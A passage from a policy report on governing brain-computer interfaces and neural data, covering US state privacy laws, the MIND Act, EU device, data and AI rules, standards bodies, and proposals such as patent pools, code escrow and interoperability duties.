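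Under Vermont's law, a company must get a user's consent before processing their data, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Even with consent, the company may process the data only as far as is reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected them for. It also needs consent to sell the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) adds that people can delete their data, get a portable copy where technically feasible, and see what a company has inferred about them.

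The gaps are large, however:

- A transfer of data in a merger doesn't count as a sale, so a new owner can acquire the recordings without asking for consent to a sale.
- Medical records covered by federal health-privacy law are exempt, which will probably exclude many people with implants.
- Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.
- It generally applies to a company with neural data from at least 3,000 Vermonters.

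That last threshold, 3,000 people, is almost 0.5% of Vermont's population. A headset maker with customers spread evenly across the country would need about 1.6 million customers to reach it, though Cooley calls it a low bar. Some separate rules on health data apply to smaller companies.

It is also unclear whether a company may train its own AI on customers' recordings. Cooley sees a credible argument that such training is necessary if it improves the product the customer signed up for. The law's exception for internal product improvement, which the Future of Privacy Forum mentions, strengthens that argument. If that argument holds, a large maker could keep its lead in data even under a strict privacy law.

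Delaware's law requires opt-in consent for neural data. It also treats inferences as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive fact, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes Illinois bills that would let individuals sue. In August, CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported that California was moving to regulate neurotechnology at work.

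The U.S. Senate's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, a year to study neural data and recommend rules, but it would put no duties on makers. The study would cover many of the gaps in the state laws, including data transfers in mergers and bankruptcies, interoperability standards and maintenance after trials. The bill would then restrict federal agencies' use of neurotechnology, but its deadlines add up to about two years and eight months. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

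### European rules

The EU has no special law on neural data, but several general laws apply to BCIs. Its medical-device regulation applies to anyone selling a medical BCI in the EU. An independent certification body checks a high-risk device's design before sale, and the maker must monitor the device afterwards. The design documents can stay secret from patients and rivals. Since January 2025, a maker that expects to stop supplying a device has had to warn authorities and hospitals, normally six months ahead, if stopping could seriously harm patients. The warning gives users time to look for help, but the rule doesn't require anyone to provide it.

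These rules usually don't cover a headset sold for relaxation, because it has no medical purpose, but the EU does apply them to some non-medical brain stimulators. The European Brain Council's *Event highlights a European strategy for neurotechnology* quotes an analysis in which half of the companies studied did not disclose in their terms and conditions that their products lacked medical certification.

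The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, does more for users who want to leave. The owner of a connected device can get the data it generates and have them sent to another company. For products that come on the market after 12 September 2026, makers must build in direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible. Someone with a headset could use the Act to send raw signals to an outside decoder. But the Act doesn't cover most information that the maker's algorithms derive from the signals, or signals that an implant discards before transmission. The Act also generally exempts products from companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue, which are often the most likely to fail.

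Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm. It has also banned using AI to infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's rules for AI inside certified medical devices, which include requirements for documentation and human oversight, don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

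In September 2026 a group that advises the Commission on ethics argued that these laws miss the larger system. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* recommends that regulators look at the devices, models, cloud services and business practices together. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's recommendations, which the Commission doesn't have to follow. They include protecting inferences from neural data and checking whether the EU's rules fit together.

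### What the rules leave to makers

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Design | Device in use | Data | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted, non-binding | Encourages privacy by design | Encourages opt-outs | Encourages consent | Encourages fair access |
| OECD Recommendation | Adopted, non-binding | Encourages standards | Encourages long-term monitoring | Encourages access and deletion | Encourages joint early research |
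| Chile's constitution | In force | Left to maker | Mostly left to maker | Courts can order deletion | Authorities can review a product |
| US state laws | Four in force, two passed | Left to maker | Left to maker | Users get consent or opt-out rights | Data portability in some states |
| MIND Act | In committee | Study only | Study, then limits on federal agencies | Study, then limits on federal agencies | Study only |
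| EU device rules | In force | Outside body checks it | Maker must monitor and warn | Little | Certificate needed for sale |
| EU Data Act | In force | New products must allow access | Left to maker | Users can get and share raw data | Outside services can compete |
| EU AI Act | Bans in force, device rules later | Maker must document it | Some uses banned | Quality rules for training data | Same rules for every seller |

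Users have gained the most control over their data and the least over the device itself. None of these measures gives an implant user a general right to refuse an update, restore an earlier version or install another company's decoder. From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of many digital products to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It exempts medical devices because they have their own rules, so someone who buys a consumer headset may get a clearer commitment about how long updates will last than someone with an implant.

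### Technical standards and who writes them

A standard could settle details that laws leave open, such as how an implant formats its messages or how a maker labels exported recordings. Most existing work has more modest aims. IEEE, an engineers' association, has a project called P7700 on the responsible design and development of neurotechnologies, chaired by Laura Cabrera, a neuroethicist at Penn State University (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026). P7700 is a "recommended practice", IEEE's term for advice to makers rather than requirements. It could help a hospital compare how responsibly two companies behave, but a device could follow advice on ethics and still not work with anyone else's decoder.

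ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, set up a joint committee on BCIs in 2022. It published a standard vocabulary in 2025 and has been working on a data format for wearables. The vocabulary matters because two laboratories can't combine recordings if they mean different things by "trial" or "event". The data format could help users more, since someone who changed headsets could still use their old recordings with the new maker's software.

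Engineers and researchers volunteer to write these standards, and their employers usually pay for their time, so large makers can send more people than patient groups can. At IEEE, participants vote on drafts, while at ISO and IEC, each country's national body has one vote. China's standards body runs the joint committee's secretariat and has helped shape its work from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU neurotechnology strategy* lists influence over standards as an advantage of moving early.

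A published standard can also contain patented methods. Standards bodies generally ask the patent owners to license these on reasonable terms, which may still include royalties that a free software project can't pay. Makers don't have to adopt a voluntary standard, but regulators and buyers can give them strong reasons to. When the FDA recognises a standard, a maker that follows it has less to prove to the agency, and a hospital can refuse to buy a device that doesn't comply.

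### The Open Knowledge Foundation's eight recommendations

After its summit in July 2026, the Open Knowledge Foundation published eight recommendations:

1. Study what brain data are and what consumer devices can really do.
2. Find out who is investing and what they plan.
3. Govern BCIs through existing public law instead of special legislation.
4. Stop treating a "normal" brain as the starting point for measurement.
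5. Hold developers responsible for harm, regardless of intent.
6. Make openness the default, including rights to repair devices and move a trained neural profile to new hardware.
7. Let affected communities govern shared data and technology, for instance through data trusts and patent pools.
8. Protect freedom of thought by banning some uses in advance, such as monitoring workers' thinking or pupils' attention.

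The fourth is too absolute for medicine, because a doctor looking for seizures needs some idea of what ordinary activity looks like. It makes more sense for a headset that scores attention, since a healthy person with unusual brain signals may get a low score for no good reason.

The foundation's idea of openness includes both published code and users' ability to audit, move and control their technology. It also suggests new exceptions to trade-secret law. This is a better goal than publishing source code alone, which is of little use to a patient without the signing key. But the recommendations don't distinguish headsets from implants or say who would check an altered device. A right to repair an implant's charger is much easier to defend than a right to install untested firmware.

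Its fifth recommendation calls for "objective liability", usually called strict liability in English, for all BCIs. A person harmed by a device wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The foundation adds that the disclaimers in standard open-source licences are insufficient. Strict liability would help patients, who can hardly investigate a company's design process, but it could also deter the volunteers and universities that the sixth recommendation depends on. A small team might stop publishing its firmware if it had to insure against every injury.

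The EU's new product-liability rules, which cover products that come on the market after 9 December 2026, are a reasonable compromise. They make manufacturers strictly liable for defects in software as well as hardware, but exclude free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that puts such software into its implant is still liable for defects in the implant. The injured person must normally prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm, though courts can ease this burden in technically complex cases.

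### Does neural data need its own law?

The foundation prefers general law, arguing that competition, consumer and child-protection law has often prevented harm better than special laws, that industry lobbyists can manipulate a special law, and that a law about "neural data" misses other ways of inferring what people think or feel.

Vermont gives some support to the point about lobbying. Its legislature considered a separate bill on neurological rights, H.814. The original version would have set enforceable privacy standards and stopped devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. Cooley reports that amendments removed all of this, leaving a statement of rights and an order to study the subject. The general privacy law passed a month later with its consent rules intact. But general laws also attract lobbyists. Vermont's governor vetoed a stronger privacy bill in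 2024, and Delaware Public Media's *Delaware updates its Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) reports that state officials noted lobbying by big technology companies over Delaware's privacy bill.

General law has a mixed record. Competition law can be too slow to help someone with a failing implant. Google's appeals against its EU fine over Android, for example, took nearly eight years. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that under American consumer law, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices because that is the FDA's job.

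The foundation's best argument is about inferences. A company that can't sell brain recordings might still guess someone's mood from their eyes, voice and heart rate. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany worry that laws about raw recordings leave companies free to sell conclusions about a person's mental health or politics. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) also considers protection for neural data insufficient. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) adds that rules based on use would protect basic research, which rules based on the data's source could obstruct.

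Supporters of special protection can reply that brain signals differ from social media posts because people can't choose what the signals reveal. Researchers at Synchron found that they could detect a user's mistake slightly before the user was aware of it. People can hardly consent meaningfully to sharing a reaction they don't yet know they have. The MIND Act's sponsors also believe that existing laws don't adequately address the use of neural data to shape behaviour. Naming neural data in a law also makes the rules clearer for companies, which most of those in the OECD's study wanted.

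These positions partly agree. Delaware's general privacy law names neural data and also covers inferences, which answers much of the objection to special laws. The foundation accepts some specific rules, since its eighth recommendation is to ban particular BCI uses. A ban on inferring employees' emotions would satisfy both sides if it applied to cameras as well as headsets.

Privacy law of either kind does little for someone whose implant's maker has gone out of business. Competition law can't help much either if no rival makes a compatible part. Implants therefore need some of their own rules on support and repair, even if neural data don't need a separate law. Farahany and her colleagues propose another duty, which would cover the device itself and require developers to act in the user's best interests, as a doctor or lawyer must. This could matter for a speech BCI with a chatbot that drafts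 the user's replies, because the user may technically have agreed to each one.

### Six ways to shift control

Reformers have proposed several ways to move control away from a single maker. Most have worked elsewhere, but hardly any have had a real trial with BCIs.

| Mechanism | Who pays | What triggers it | Closest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent pool | Licensees, or owners who give up royalties | Owners agree to join | Video standards and HIV medicines |
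| Data trust | Members, funders or approved data users | Members sign over control of access | A Swiss health-data cooperative |
| Code escrow | Maker, and so partly its customers | Insolvency or the end of support | Business software and internet domain names |
| Interoperability duty | Makers, then buyers | Sale of a new product | Phone chargers in the EU |
| Public procurement | Taxpayers or insured people | A tender or coverage decision | China's purchase of cochlear implants |
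| Merger control | Merging companies and the regulator | A large enough deal | Cochlear's purchase of Oticon |

#### Patent pools and data trusts

In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, so a newcomer can make one agreement instead of one with each owner. Companies formed one for the MPEG-2 video standard in 1997. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, has let generic manufacturers make HIV drugs for poorer countries. It works partly because those manufacturers already have factories and know how to make the drugs. Few companies could start making someone else's brain implant, even with a license to every patent. A BCI pool could also fail if the owner of one essential patent stayed out, and it wouldn't include trade secrets unless the owners agreed to share them.

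A data trust would hold rights over people's recordings and decide who may use them, with a legal duty to act for those people. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, similarly lets members choose which research projects may use their health data. Implant users might have more bargaining power than expected despite being few. Neuralink's 50,000 hours of recordings come from a few dozen people, so losing even ten of them would matter. However, they may be reluctant to bargain hard with a company they depend on for their implant. A trust for headset users would need thousands of members before any company noticed, and that many people's recordings would attract hackers. The trust could also run out of money, so its rules should specify who gets the recordings if it closes.

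#### Code escrow and a support fund

With code escrow, a maker would deposit its source code, drawings and test records with an independent agent, who would release them to a successor if the maker became insolvent or stopped supporting the implant. Business customers have used such contracts for decades. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, requires the companies that sell them to deposit customer records regularly so that another company can take over.

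An implant deposit is harder to get right. The files are useless if they are out of date, so the agent should regularly try to build working firmware from them. The successor also needs the signing key, but a thief who stole it from the agent could install software on every patient's implant. Splitting the key into five parts, any three of which are enough to use it, would reduce that risk. Bankruptcy can also delay the release while a court decides what the company's creditors may claim. A hospital that already holds a licence to use the code is in a better position, because US law generally lets a licensee keep its rights when a bankrupt company abandons the contract.

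Someone also has to pay the engineers who use the files. If basic support for 500 users cost $1 million a year for three years, a maker saving for it on its own would need to set aside $6,000 per implant. If many small makers shared a fund and each had a 54% chance of failing within 15 years, as in the earlier illustration, the fund would need about $3,200 per implant, ignoring interest and inflation. It could still run short if an investment slump closed several makers at once.

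#### Interoperability duties

A legislature can require makers to use compatible parts instead of waiting for them to agree. Since December 2024, new phones sold in the EU have had to charge through a USB-C socket. A similar rule for implant chargers would help users whose implant maker had closed. Makers would pay to redesign their products and probably pass on some of the cost.

The Living Library's *The impact of data portability on user empowerment, innovation and competition*, which reposts an OECD summary, warns that interoperability requirements can place a disproportionate burden on small companies in fast-changing markets. It adds that data portability helps competition only if competitors can use the data effectively. As with voluntary standards, a sensible interoperability duty would therefore start with chargers and external controllers, and could also cover labelled recordings.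 It would need a deadline for fixing faults, since a dominant maker could publish an interface that technically works but keeps breaking.

#### Procurement

A public buyer can set conditions without a new law. China's purchase of cochlear implants showed that a public buyer can force down prices, and the NIH required open designs when it funded new nerve stimulators. Neither is quite an example of buying implants on the condition that the maker opens an interface. The MIND Act would only have the FTC consider procurement preferences for companies that meet certain standards.

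The main danger is that a buyer may have only one supplier. If only one company makes a speech implant that works, a hospital will probably waive its conditions rather than deny patients the implant. Buyers can reduce this risk by announcing their conditions years ahead and starting with those that cost makers little, such as a published message format. Procurement conditions have much less effect on headsets, because most headset buyers are individuals.

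#### Merger control

Merger review lets a regulator act before a company controls more devices and recordings. But blocking a sale can leave patients with a weaker maker or none, a difficulty illustrated by Britain's approval of Cochlear's purchase of Oticon's implant business. In 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit after Google promised not to use European users' health data for advertising for ten years. A buyer of a BCI company could make the same promise and agree to support existing implants for their remaining expected life.

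Such promises expire, and regulators must keep checking that the company honours them. Small deals may escape review. The EU's main test is based on the companies' revenue, so a large company could buy a start-up with valuable recordings but no sales without having to notify the European Commission, although some countries, including Germany, also consider the price. US rules depend more on the value of the deal and would cover most purchases of a leading implant maker. Regulators in either place could still miss a deal in which a large company hired a start-up's engineers and licensed its data without buying the company.
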